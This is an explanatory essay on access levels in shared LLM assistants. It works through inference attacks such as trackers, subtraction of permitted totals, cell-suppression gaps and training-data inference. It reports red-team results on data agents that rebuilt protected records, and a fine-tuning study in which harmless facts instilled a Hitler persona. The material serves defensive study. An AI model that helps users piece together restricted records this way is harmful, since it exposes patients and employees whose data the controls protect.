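# Can one language model safely serve users with different levels of access?

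## Access levels, and where a model holds restricted information

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to answer questions and write. Many organisations want one assistant built on such a model to serve people who are allowed to see different information. In a clinic, for example, doctors, billing clerks and patients might all use the same assistant. A doctor may ask about any patient in her care. A clerk needs appointment times and charges but should not read a psychiatrist's notes, and a patient may see only his own record. The clinic wants all of them to get full use of the assistant, without any line of questioning revealing to the clerk or the patient what only the doctor may know.

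The problem is older than language models. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlorer (1983) described a hospital database that gives doctors direct access to medical records but administrators only statistical summaries. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same example, but replaced the database with a language model trained on a clinic's data. They warn that users can easily trick such a model into giving information to people who should not have it.

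Hospitals are already installing assistants of this kind. Epic, whose records software runs in more than 3,700 hospitals, has one assistant for clinicians (Art), one for billing staff (Penny) and one for patients (Emmie). In August 2026, an Epic executive described them as parts of "a single integrated system", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Before some visits, Emmie talks with the patient, and then Emmie and Art draw up a list of topics for the physician. More than 300 healthcare organisations use Art's summaries. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* adds that Art is to answer clinicians' questions from notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data, while Emmie, according to Epic, explains to patients why they owe what they do. An integrated system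 may use more than one language model, but these assistants draw on the same records and pass material to each other, which raises the question of who can learn what.

### Access levels and their order

An access level is the set of information or abilities that a user may receive. Governments call it a clearance. Restricted information is whatever a user's access level does not cover, so a psychiatric note is restricted for the clerk but not for the doctor. Records fall into security domains, which Jayaraman and colleagues define as collections of records that all require the same credentials, such as files with the same group on their access lists. The doctor's access level might cover two domains, clinical notes and billing, while the clerk's might cover only billing.

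In this design, a system around the model checks the user's credentials, looks up which domains the user may access, and attaches the result to every question, where the user cannot change it, so the model does not have to work out who is asking.

The military worked out the theory of ordered levels. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* describes the levels, which run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. "Secret" was originally meant for information whose exposure could cause deaths, and "Top Secret" for information whose exposure could cause many. Officials could read a document only if their clearance was at least as high as its classification. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, turned this practice into a mathematical model of a computer with many users. They counted it as a compromise if someone accessed information without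 the right clearance or without a need to know.

Need-to-know turns the ladder into something more like a branching tree. The clerk can see every patient's charges and the patient can see his own diagnosis, and neither access level contains the other. Mathematicians call this a partial order: one level dominates another if it covers everything the other covers, and some pairs do not compare at all. With that in hand, Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the model's two rules compactly:

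- **No reading upward.** A user may observe an object only if the user's clearance dominates the object's classification.
- **No writing downward.** A user may alter an object only if the object's classification dominates the level at which the user is currently working.

The second rule applies to everyone except a few subjects whom the system trusts to put information only where it belongs. It is less obvious than the first, and Bell and LaPadula added it only in a later report, out of concern about malicious software. Suppose a user without clearance writes a useful-looking program and leaves it where an administrator cleared to Secret will run it. The program runs with the administrator's rights, so it can read Secret files. If it can also copy them into an unclassified file, its author can read the copy, and nobody has opened a file marked above their clearance.

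A strict version of this rule is awkward for a shared language model. In some systems, a process starts at a low level, picks up the label of every file it reads, and puts all those labels on everything it writes. Anderson warns that without care "everything ends up in the highest compartment". Under this rule, if a model has read all the clinic's records, only doctors may see its answers, even one about the clinic's opening hours. For the same model to serve the clerk too, either it must answer her without drawing on the restricted material, or someone needs a good argument that a given answer contains none of it.

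### Where the restricted information sits

How hard that is depends on where the material is. It is hardest when the material is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Organisations often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. What the model learns is spread through its weights, so an administrator has no separate record to lock or delete, and the right question may bring the material out. Epic, for example, plans a March 2027 release of Curiosity, a model that learns from patient charts in Cosmos, a research database covering more than 320 million patients. Anyone who wants to restrict access to what a model learns this way must act before or during training, for instance by keeping separate weights for separate domains, as Permissioned LLMs do.

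Access is easier to control for retrieved documents than for training data. The system fetches documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's input before it answers. Each document keeps its own permissions until it enters the input, so the system can first check them against the user's access level and leave out what the user may not see. Once a document is in the input, though, the model can use any part of it. Microsoft's *FineACL*, a research project on access controls for models and agents, covers both training data and retrieved documents because companies fine-tune models on internal data and then add retrieval, which increases the risk. Microsoft has put the project's controls into Copilot Tuning, a product organisations use to fine-tune models on their own data.

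Some assistants also keep notes between conversations. If several users share those notes, a doctor's remark can shape a later answer to a clerk, even though the clerk never opened a record. This is writing downward in Bell and LaPadula's sense, even if nobody intended it.

Finally, the model can call on tools and databases while it works, such as the appointment system or the billing ledger. Their safety depends on whose credentials the call uses. If the assistant queries the ledger with the clerk's credentials, the ledger's existing checks still apply to her. If it uses one powerful account for everybody, those checks pass every time, and only the model's own discretion limits what the clerk can get from the ledger.

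Some restrictions apply to abilities rather than records. A developer may want its model to help verified security professionals write code that exploits a software flaw, but to refuse the same help to unverified users. This is the idea behind verified-user programmes. The model may have built up the skill from public text and general programming practice, so there is no document to filter out and no obvious domain to omit from training. The restricted ability also overlaps with permitted ones, since repairing a flaw requires much of the same analysis as exploiting it.

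### Who the attacker is

The most important attacker for this problem is a user with a valid account. In *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, Adam and Wortmann (1989) assume that the system already identifies its users correctly and keeps outsiders out. Their "snooper" is an authorised user who misuses data normally available to him.

Adam and Wortmann give the example of a hospital database that lets a researcher ask for counts of patients but not for individual records. The researcher already knows that a certain Mr X is 42 and works for the ABC company. He asks how many male patients aged 42 work for ABC, and the answer is one. He then asks how many of those patients have a diagnosis of schizophrenia. If the answer is one, he has learned Mr X's diagnosis. If it is zero, he has learned that Mr X does not have schizophrenia, which they count as a partial compromise. The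 database never gave a name; the researcher identified Mr X from outside knowledge, and it is hard to determine how much else he knows. Adam and Wortmann call assumptions about such prior knowledge crucial to an effective defence.

A user can also ask the same question in different forms. Denning (1980), in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, proposed computing each answer from a random sample of the matching records, so that no answer is quite exact. The sample depends on how the user phrases the condition, so someone who puts the same condition in several equivalent forms gets several different errors and can average them out. Giving all equivalent forms the same answer would prevent this, but Denning notes that recognising them is computationally intractable even for the logical formulas of a database language, and English has far more ways to ask the same thing.

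One early control refused any query that shared too many records with the same user's previous queries. As Adam and Wortmann point out, this does not stop several users from dividing the queries between them and combining the answers. One person with two accounts could do the same.

A shared assistant therefore has to protect restricted information from a correctly identified lower-access user who asks many questions, rephrases them, has outside knowledge and pools answers with others. Stolen passwords and indiscreet doctors are also dangers, but they need different remedies.

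### Access control, inference control and noninterference

Protection against this user can mean three different things, and a system may achieve one of them while failing at another.

Access control decides who may fetch a record, so the clerk who asks for the psychiatric note does not get it. Bell and LaPadula's rules are a form of access control. In a passage that Rushby quotes, they said their model anticipates protection of "information containers rather than of the information itself". The computer scientist John McLean illustrated the weakness with an imaginary system, System Z, which obeys both rules but lets any user have the administrator temporarily declassify any file, so everybody can read everything. Bell replied that changing labels was not a legal move in the model, and McLean answered that this restriction was not stated in the model. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control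 Models* adds that such controls do not reach covert channels, which are paths that nobody designed for communication, such as the time a system takes to respond.

Inference control concerns what a user can deduce from answers he is allowed to have. Two permitted counts revealed Mr X's diagnosis without breaking any access rule. Denning finds that access controls, authentication, flow controls and encryption do not deal successfully with inference, and she aims only to make deduction unacceptably difficult. The danger often comes from aggregation, in which individually permitted items reveal something restricted when combined. For example, a clerk who knows that a patient comes every Thursday at ten, and that the clinic reserves that hour for HIV treatment, can deduce the patient's diagnosis.

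Noninterference is the strictest of the three. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it without mentioning files or permissions at all. Their definition considers everything that users do to a system, in order, and asks whether deleting some users' actions would change what other users see. Let *w* be any sequence of actions, each by a particular user. Let see(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after the system has carried out *w* from its starting state, and let remove(*G*, *w*) be the same sequence with every action by members of group *G* taken out. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *H* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

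see(*u*, *w*) = see(*u*, remove(*G*, *w*)).

With doctors as *G* and clerks as *H*, two lines illustrate it:

1. A doctor records a diagnosis; a clerk asks for Tuesday's free appointments and sees "9:00, 9:30".
2. No doctor records anything; the clerk asks the same question and sees "9:00, 9:30".

The two displays must match, and so must every other pair constructed this way. For ordered levels, Goguen and Meseguer require that users never interfere with users at a lower level. This condition rules out leaks that access control allows. Suppose the system tells the clerk "you may not open that file" when a doctor has created the file, and "no such file" otherwise. The first message reveals to the clerk that the file exists, even though the clerk cannot read it.

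Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sees the advantage over access control in this independence from any mechanism: the definition states what security is, and engineers can then prove that a given mechanism provides it. The same test carries over to a language model if its restricted training data and documents count as inputs. Change them, keep everything else fixed, and the clerk's answers should stay as they were. Since models usually choose their words partly at random, the comparison has to be between the probabilities of the possible answers. (Differential privacy relaxes the demand, and allows a small, bounded change.)

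Few organisations could function with noninterference everywhere. The hospital researcher's count of schizophrenia patients goes up when a doctor records a new case, so the count violates noninterference, and a hospital that wants research has to permit it. Rushby shows how to write such exceptions into a policy by letting information pass downward only through a trusted component. A proof can then establish that nothing gets out by another route, but it doesn't determine what the component should let through.

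Goguen and Meseguer wrote that their approach does not address inferring unauthorised information from authorised information, whether by logic or by statistics. It therefore does not cover the researcher's counts or the Thursday appointments. The assistant could satisfy noninterference, with every answer to the clerk independent of anything a doctor entered, and the clerk could still work out from the timetable who has HIV.

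## How permitted totals reveal one record: the tracker attack

The researcher who learned Mr X's diagnosis needed two counts, each covering at most one person. Database designers tried early on to prevent this by refusing any figure that covered so few people, but by the late 1970s researchers had shown that a user could get round the rule with a few permitted questions and a subtraction.

They studied statistical databases, which, like the hospital's, give some users counts and sums but not individual records. The user states a condition, such as "female and in the computer science department". The system finds the matching records, called the query set, and returns only the count or the total.

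### Limits on the size of the query set

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, illustrated the problem with 12 invented employees of a university:

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary | Political contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | $20,000 | $50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | $15,000 | $100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 | $200 |
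| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 | $50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | $18,000 | $0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 | $150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | $10,000 | $20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | $18,000 | $500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | $3,000 | $10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | $20,000 | $15 |
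| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 | $100 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | $3,000 | $0 |

A user knows that Dodd is a female computer science professor and wants to find out her salary. If the database answers every query, he can ask how many female computer science professors there are, learn that there is one, and ask for the total of their salaries, which is Dodd's salary.

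A minimum size for query sets blocks that question, but he can get the same answer by subtracting one permitted total from another. The salaries of all 12 employees add up to $194,000, and those of everyone except female computer science professors add up to $179,000. The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000. The two query sets hold 12 and 11 records, so both meet any reasonable minimum.

The rule therefore needs an upper limit as well. The administrator chooses a number *k*, and a database of *n* records answers a query only when the query set has between *k* and *n* − *k* records. A query set above the upper limit leaves out fewer than *k* people, and subtracting its total from the total for the whole database would give the total for those few. With *k* = 2, the university's database answers queries that match between 2 and 10 records, so it no longer gives even the total of all 12 salaries.

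### The individual tracker

Jan Schlorer found a way round this rule for counts, and Denning and colleagues showed that it works for sums too. The user splits what he knows about Dodd into two parts, "female" and "computer science professor", and asks two questions:

1. What is the total salary of all women? (5 records, $90,000)
2. What is the total salary of the women who are not computer science professors? (4 records, $75,000)

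Both query sets are within the limits, and the difference is again $15,000. To check that nobody else fits the description, he asks for the corresponding counts and gets 5 − 4 = 1.

In general, let *C* be the condition that singles out the target, and split it so that *C* = *A* and *B*. The tracker is the condition *T* = *A* and not *B*. Writing *q* for any count or sum over the records that match a condition,

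*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

Dodd's record alone is too small a query set, so the user pads it with a tracker. The user asks for the total for Dodd and four other women, then subtracts the total for those four.

When no split gives query sets of a permitted size, the user can pad a query with people who have nothing to do with the target. Adam and Wortmann apply this to Mr X, the 42-year-old man at the ABC company, using the hospital's female patients as padding. Say there are 400 of them. The user asks how many patients are either female or 42-year-old men at ABC, and the answer is 401, so Mr X is the only such man. The user then asks how many are either female, or 42-year-old men at ABC who have schizophrenia. If the answer is still 401, Mr X has schizophrenia, and if it is 400, he does not.

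The method fails if the user knows too little. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science finds two people who fit, Dodd and Irons. He can establish that one of them earns $15,000, but not which. Real records are usually easier to single out. In a medical database that Schlorer examined, ten or fewer characteristics identified 98 out of 100 randomly chosen records. A user who knows ten facts about a patient can try every way of splitting those facts in two with at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries, which a short program could send.

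### The general tracker

An individual tracker works for only one target, so the user has to build a new one for each person. Denning and colleagues found that a single condition can work for everyone in the database, and that the user can find it without already knowing anything about anyone in it. Any condition *T* that matches between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records is a general tracker. In the university, that means between 4 and 8 records. "Male" matches seven, so it qualifies.

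The user first works out the total for the whole database, which he may not ask for directly:

*Q* = *q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*) = $104,000 + $90,000 = $194,000.

He then asks for the salaries of everyone who is male or a female computer science professor (8 records, $119,000), and of everyone who is not male or is a female computer science professor (5 records, $90,000). Dodd's salary follows from

*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *Q*,

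which here is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. Between them, the two padded questions count everybody once and Dodd a second time. Taking away everybody once leaves Dodd.

The limits on the tracker's size ensure that the database will answer. A forbidden small query set has fewer than *k* records, so if *T* matches at most *n* − 2*k* records, adding the small set to it gives fewer than *n* − *k*. The same must hold for "not *T*", which matches at most *n* − 2*k* records only if *T* matches at least 2*k*.

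A general tracker also recovers totals that the database refuses because they cover too many people. Eleven of the 12 employees are male, professors, or both, and the user can calculate that they gave a total of $1,185. The 12 together gave $1,195, so the remaining employee, Irons, gave $10.

The administrator could block general trackers by choosing a larger *k*, since none can exist when *k* is more than a quarter of *n*. With *k* = 4, the university would answer only queries that match between 4 and 8 records. Denning and colleagues get around this with a "double tracker", a pair of conditions where every record that matches one also matches the other. It works until *k* exceeds a third of *n*. For the university, they use "mathematics" and "professor". Most of the formula cancels out in this case, leaving one subtraction. The four mathematicians contributed $900, and with Dodd included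 the total is $950, so Dodd contributed $50. For still larger values of *k* they had no uniform method, but they report that individual trackers usually exist even when *k* is close to half of *n*. By then the database would refuse nearly every question and be of little use to honest researchers.

### How common trackers are

A database certainly has a general tracker if it holds at least 4*k* records and they fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. This condition is easy to meet. For *k* = 5, a hospital database meets it with 20 patients who have eleven different ages between them. Denning and colleagues also estimated that, if people fall into the classes at random, the probability that a database has no general tracker drops below 1 per cent with as few as nine records.

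Finding a tracker is also fairly easy. Schlorer calculated that if all the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 per cent of the possible query sets belong to trackers, so a first guess will probably succeed. That assumption favours the attacker, and Denning and colleagues admit that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases. But when *k* is small compared with *n*, trackers can have a very wide range of query set sizes. In a database of 10,000 patients with *k* = 10, any condition that matches between 20 and 9,980 of them will work. "Female" or "over fifty" would do in almost any hospital.

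They concluded that a database cannot keep individual records completely secret while giving exact statistics for any subset a user chooses. An administrator can instead divide the records into fixed blocks and answer only questions about whole blocks, so users can isolate a block but never a person. Or the system can give inexact answers, for example by adding noise. Ten years later, Adam and Wortmann reviewed the field and found a consensus that defeating a size limit was "straight forward and cheap".

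### Limits on overlap between queries

Trackers work because the user can ask about two groups that are nearly the same. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton studied a rule in *Secure Databases* (1979) that prevents this by allowing any two queries to have at most *r* records in common.

In their model every query is a sum over exactly *k* records (so *k* is now the size of each query set, not just a minimum), and the user already knows *l* of the values. They proved that he needs at least

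1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1)) / *r*

queries to find a value he does not know. To isolate one value, he has to make all the other unknown values cancel out, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. His first query brings in *k* records. Apart from the target and the *l* values he knows, every one of them must turn up again, and each later query can repeat at most *r*.

For sums over 100 records with an overlap of at most 10, and a user who knows nothing in advance, the formula gives 10.9, so he needs at least 11 queries. Adam and Wortmann write that for typical values the bound is "not a practical hindrance". Because it is only a lower bound, a real attack may take more queries, but not always many more. Even with the strictest useful limit, an overlap of one record, Dobkin and colleagues give a method that never takes more than 2*k* − 1 queries.

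The method is easiest to see with *k* = 3. The user wants to know *X*, and chooses six other people, whose values he arranges in two rows:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *c* |
| *d* | *e* | *f* |

He asks for the total of each row, *a* + *b* + *c* and *d* + *e* + *f*. Then he asks for the total of each column plus the target: *a* + *d* + *X*, *b* + *e* + *X* and *c* + *f* + *X*. No two of these five queries share more than one record. Subtracting the two row totals from the three column totals leaves 3*X*.

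Other statistics are not necessarily safer than sums. If the database returns only the median of *k* values, then 3(*k* + 1)/2 + 2 queries are enough to determine somebody's value exactly, though the user cannot choose whose.

Overlap limits do give some protection. The attack with rows and columns needs a database of at least *k*² − *k* + 1 records, or 9,901 when *k* is 100. Dobkin and colleagues proved that, for the same *k* and an overlap limit of one, a user with no prior knowledge cannot isolate a value in a database of fewer than 5,050 records with any series of such sums.

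This restriction makes the database very hard to use. As Adam and Wortmann point out, it cannot release figures both for a group and for part of that group, such as all patients and the patients who had a particular treatment. Once a hospital has given a figure for all its patients, it must refuse every later query that covers more than *r* of them, because the first figure already included them all.

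It is also hard to enforce. The system has to keep an up-to-date profile of every user and compare each new query with all of that user's earlier ones, and each comparison takes time in proportion to the size of the database. Users who pool their answers still escape it. (Query auditing replaces the fixed overlap limit with a check on what the earlier answers reveal in combination.)

Replacing free questions with a short fixed menu does not necessarily help either. Dobkin and colleagues describe nine political donors, sorted by industry, party, region and how much the administration favours them. Users can see only 12 totals, each covering three donors, but from these they can calculate what each of the nine gave. *DeSIA* (2025) presents an attack on fixed sets of published statistics and likewise finds that even a limited number of them can put individuals at risk.

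### Totals through a language model

Size limits are still in use. Snowflake's data platform lets an administrator set a minimum group size that depends on the user's role, according to its documentation page *Aggregation policies*. In one example, administrators can query a table freely, while everyone else gets results only for groups of at least five. Snowflake warns that someone who makes enough attempts could still work out a value from an individual row, and it recommends the feature for partners the data's owner already trusts.

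AWS's *Considerations and limitations*, written for its data-sharing service Clean Rooms, gives an example close to the Dodd example. The salaries in a sales department total 1,000,000, or 950,000 without Jane, so Jane earns 50,000. Both queries pass a check on minimum group size. AWS tells customers to assume that the person running the queries is trying to extract individual data, and suggests using an access budget together with differential privacy.

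An assistant that reports totals from a restricted table has the same weakness. If the university put a language model in front of its payroll, the model could refuse every time to say what Dodd earns, and a user could still find out. He asks for the total salary of all the women, then for the total salary of the women who are not computer science professors, and subtracts the second total from the first to get Dodd's salary. Neither question mentions Dodd, and a payroll analyst might have good reason to ask either. Training the model to be firmer about individual salaries would not prevent this, and training it to refuse questions like these would withhold statistics that the user is supposed to have.

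Researchers have recently tested this on working systems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, examined six data agents, which are assistants in which a language model plans and runs database queries to answer a request. Among many other attacks, they tried to reconstruct protected records from queries that were each permitted. In one version, the attacker asked the questions step by step. In the other, he gave the agent a single broad task, and the agent itself chose the queries and combined the results. Each system faced 25 attempts of each kind, and the attacks succeeded at these rates:

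| System | Attacker asks step by step | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| Google's BigQuery agent | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks' agent | 0% | 4% |

Changing the language model helped but did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues ran one of the open-source agents with four different models. The step-by-step attack succeeded 16 to 44 per cent of the time, and the version in which the agent does the planning succeeded 4 to 40 per cent of the time. The second version is also worrying because the attacker no longer has to know what a tracker is.

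The low figures offer limited reassurance because Wang and colleagues fixed all the attacks in advance and did not adjust them when they failed, whereas a real user can rephrase and try again. One of the open-source agents also often resisted attacks only because it failed to connect to the database. Databricks' agent did better because it blocked most attempts to make it break its rules, often citing the policy it was following. But across the six systems, the researchers found that policy checks covered one step at a time and did not track what the answers had revealed together.

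A model could in principle do that tracking by reviewing the conversation before it answers. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how well models do this. They gave each model the earlier questions, the new one and a rule about what was confidential, then asked whether answering would leak anything. Some of the question sequences used sums, counts and averages that reveal a record by subtraction. GPT-4o recognised 50 per cent of these as unsafe and DeepSeek-R1 47 per cent. A much smaller model that they had trained for the task recognised 80 per cent, but it was somewhat more likely than GPT-4o to reject harmless questions.

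Those models are old, and newer ones may well detect more. But a model can only assess the questions it is shown. If the user asks for the women's total on Monday and asks the second question in a new conversation on Tuesday, or gets a colleague to ask it, neither conversation contains a suspicious sequence.

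## Withholding table cells, and why one blank is not enough

A statistical office decides in advance which tables to publish and gives every reader the same ones, so it can check them all together before anyone sees them. Because it takes no questions, it does not have to watch for suspicious sequences of them. Readers can still subtract published figures from one another, as they do with a tracker, so an office that wants to hide one figure usually has to hide several.

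### Which cells are sensitive

Many published tables give totals, such as the turnover of companies by industry and region. If a region has only one company in some industry, that cell reveals the company's turnover. De Waal and Coutinho (2020), in *Solving the Disclosure Auditing Problem for Secondary Cell Suppression*, describe two kinds of rule for less obvious cases. Under a dominance rule, a cell is sensitive if a few contributors account for most of its total. A prior/posterior rule is based on how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure. Under its simplest form, the *p*% rule, a cell is sensitive if any contributor can estimate another's figure to within *p* per cent.

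Suppose *p* is 20 and a cell of 160 consists of contributions of 155, 4 and 1. The company that contributed 4 can subtract its own figure and conclude that the largest company contributed at most 156, which is less than 1 per cent too high. The second-largest contributor can always make the closest estimate because it has the most to subtract, so the office only needs to check its estimate. The cell is safe if the companies other than the two largest contributed a total of at least *p* per cent of the largest contribution. Here they contributed 1, and the cell would be safe only if they had contributed at least 31.

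The office leaves sensitive cells blank, which statisticians call primary suppression.

### From one blank to four

Fischetti and Salazar (2001), in *Solving the Cell Suppression Problem on Tabular Data with Linear Constraints*, show why that is not enough with a small table of business investment, in millions of guilders:

| Activity | Region A | Region B | Region C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
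| I | 20 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| II | 8 | 19 | 22 | 49 |
| III | 17 | 32 | 12 | 61 |
| Total | 45 | 101 | 44 | 190 |

The office considers the 22 for Activity II in Region C confidential. If it blanks only that cell, anyone can work out the figure from the rest of the row, since 49 − 8 − 19 = 22.

A second blank in the same row, at Region A, prevents this, but a reader can still use the column to get 44 − 10 − 12 = 22. So the office also blanks the 12 below. That is the only blank in its row, so a reader can restore it (61 − 17 − 32 = 12) and then use the column as before. A fourth blank, for Activity III in Region A, stops the subtraction. The four blanks form a rectangle, with two in every row and column they touch. The three extra blanks are called complementary suppressions, and they withhold harmless figures only because those figures would reveal the sensitive one.

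### What the attacker can still work out

The attacker can no longer find the exact figure, but he can narrow it down. He treats each blank as an unknown. Let *y* be the sensitive figure, *a* the other blank in its row, and *b* and *c* the blanks for Activity III in Regions A and C. The published totals give him four equations:

- *a* + *y* = 30
- *b* + *c* = 29
- *a* + *b* = 25
- *c* + *y* = 34

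These equations do not determine *y*, because the fourth follows from the other three. But they give the other unknowns in terms of *y*: *a* = 30 − *y*, *b* = *y* − 5 and *c* = 34 − *y*. Investment cannot be negative, so *y* must be between 5 and 30. For bigger tables, a computer finds the two limits by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value a quantity can take under linear equations and inequalities.

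The range from 5 to 30 makes the office's protection look somewhat better than it is. *y* can be 5 only if Activity II's investment in Region A was 25, and 30 only if it was 0. The real figure was 8, and Fischetti and Salazar call values like 0 and 25 quite unreasonable. If the attacker already knows every blanked figure to within 50 per cent, the range shrinks to between 18 and 26.

The office counts a sensitive cell as protected if the attacker's range extends at least a set distance below and above the true value. It chooses these distances for each cell. In their worked example, Fischetti and Salazar require 5 below and 8 above, so the range must reach down to 17 and up to 30. The four blanks just meet this requirement against an attacker who knows only that investment is not negative. The range is too narrow at both ends for the attacker who knows the figures to within 50 per cent, so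 here too protection depends on what the attacker already knows.

The office can also set a minimum width for the range without specifying where it must lie. An attacker who guesses the middle is then less likely to get close to the true value. In the narrower range above, the middle is exactly 22.

### Finding the cheapest set of blanks

Since every extra blank takes a harmless figure away from readers, the office wants to lose as little as possible. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if it blanks cell *i* and 0 if it publishes it, and let *w*ᵢ be the cost of losing that cell. The problem is to minimise

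*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

subject to the condition that, for every sensitive cell with true value *t*,

- the smallest value the attacker can derive is at most *t* − *L*,
- the largest is at least *t* + *U*, and
- the two are at least *S* apart,

where *L*, *U* and *S* are the protection levels the office has chosen for that cell. If the cost of a cell is simply its value, the four blanks in the investment table cost 8 + 22 + 17 + 12 = 59, and no cheaper set protects the 22. A similar rectangle that uses Activity I instead of Activity III would cost 60.

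With nine inner cells, one can almost do this by hand. In general the problem is strongly NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solves every case quickly very probably does not exist. Real tables are often manageable all the same. In 1999, Fischetti and Salazar found the best solution for two-dimensional tables of up to 250,000 cells, 10,000 of them sensitive, on a personal computer. Their 2001 method also handles tables with more dimensions and sets of linked tables, and they tried it on data from national statistical offices:

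| Table | Cells | Sensitive cells | Extra blanks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 16,514 | 4,923 | 27 | 1 minute |
| Four-dimensional | 4,992 | 517 | 261 | 82 minutes |
| Linked tables (four sets) | 1,141–1,254 | 165–310 | 181–274 | 20–44 minutes |

The large two-dimensional table needed few extra blanks because its thousands of sensitive cells mostly protected each other. More dimensions make the problem much harder. In one group of random four-dimensional tables with just 128 inner cells, the program solved only three out of ten within three hours. Today's computers are far faster than the Pentium II machines used in those tests, but the difficulty still grows quickly with the number of totals that link the cells.

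Quick approximate methods can be wasteful. On the four-dimensional table, Fischetti and Salazar's first approximation lost 90 per cent more information than necessary, and they thought the procedures that offices commonly used were probably no better.

### Where suppression fails

Protecting each table separately may not protect them together. If two tables draw on the same data, a reader may be able to calculate a figure that is blank in one from totals in the other. Fischetti and Salazar cite work from 1998 in which Gordon Sande used linear programming to extract confidential information from surveys that reputable statistical offices had recently published.

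In *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack*, Cox (2010) found that suppression can fail, "sometimes fatally", when offices choose the blanks without solving the mathematical problem rigorously. A rigorous solution guarantees certain conditions, but Cox showed that other weaknesses remain. It also tends to protect too much, which makes the data less useful. Some people had proposed making up for this by publishing the exact range of possible values for each blank. Cox showed that, for two standard measures of sensitivity, these ranges put the data at further risk even when they count as safe, and in some situations reveal the data completely.

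De Waal and Coutinho examine a different flaw, which comes from testing the blanks one at a time. Return to the cell of 160 with contributions of 155, 4 and 1, and put it in a table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 160 | 340 | 500 |
| Row 2 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Row 3 | 610 | 270 | 880 |
| Total | 820 | 670 | 1,490 |

The office blanks all four cells in the first two rows. An outsider can then work out only that the 160 lies between 100 and 210. The usual test requires this range to cover at least 130 to 190, so the table passes.

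But readers can still calculate from the first column that its two blanks add up to 820 − 610 = 210. A company that contributed 28 of the 50 in Row 2 can subtract its 28 and learn that the largest company in Row 1 contributed at most 182. The true figure is 155, so the estimate is within 20 per cent, which the office's rule forbids. If the office had merged the two rows and published 210 as a single cell, that cell would have counted as sensitive under the same rule.

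De Waal and Coutinho therefore use a stricter test, which applies the rule to every combination of blanks whose total a reader can calculate, including differences between blanks. An earlier version of the test required solving one very large optimisation problem. They replace it with many small linear programs, each with one attacker and one target fixed in advance. A table with two sensitive cells and four other blanks needs 22 programs.

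De Waal and Coutinho also found that τ-ARGUS, a program for protecting tables, chose patterns that fail the stricter test. In a slightly larger version of the table above, it chose the same four blanks, with a total value of 610. The safe rectangle with the lowest total value comes to 1,380, so meeting the stricter test more than doubles the value withheld. They built only a prototype, and they assume that contributors do not pool what they know.

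### Deleting text before training

An organisation can try something similar with a language model by removing restricted passages or documents before training so that the model never learns them. (Filtering documents when a user asks a question is a separate method.) *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes such a pipeline for knowledge related to biological threats. The pipeline uses a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small machine-learning classifier to select which of them to remove. The classifier adds less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training. Documents with none of the listed terms stay in without further review.

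The pipeline resembles primary suppression because it checks each document separately, but not what someone could infer from the remaining documents together. Suppose the clinic trains a model for its clerks on everything except the psychiatric notes. The billing records still show which patients have regular blood tests for lithium, a drug that doctors prescribe mainly for bipolar disorder.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would put such clues together by itself. They trained GPT-3.5 further on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". No document said that one of these places was Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place in question. The geometry is much like that of the investment table, because each distance puts the unknown city on a circle,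 and enough circles meet at a single point. When asked which city the code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 per cent of the time, without writing out any reasoning. It could also often pick out a typical food of the unknown city's country from those of neighbouring countries.

GPT-4 did better, which suggests the ability improves as models become more capable. But Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that matter for safety. They also used specially built training data, with thousands of clues about each city and little else.

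Later experiments needed fewer clues. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) reports training a model on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none identified him on its own, yet the model took on his persona. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) finds that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret later training data. This matters for an organisation that fine-tunes a public model, because the organisation controls only the later data.

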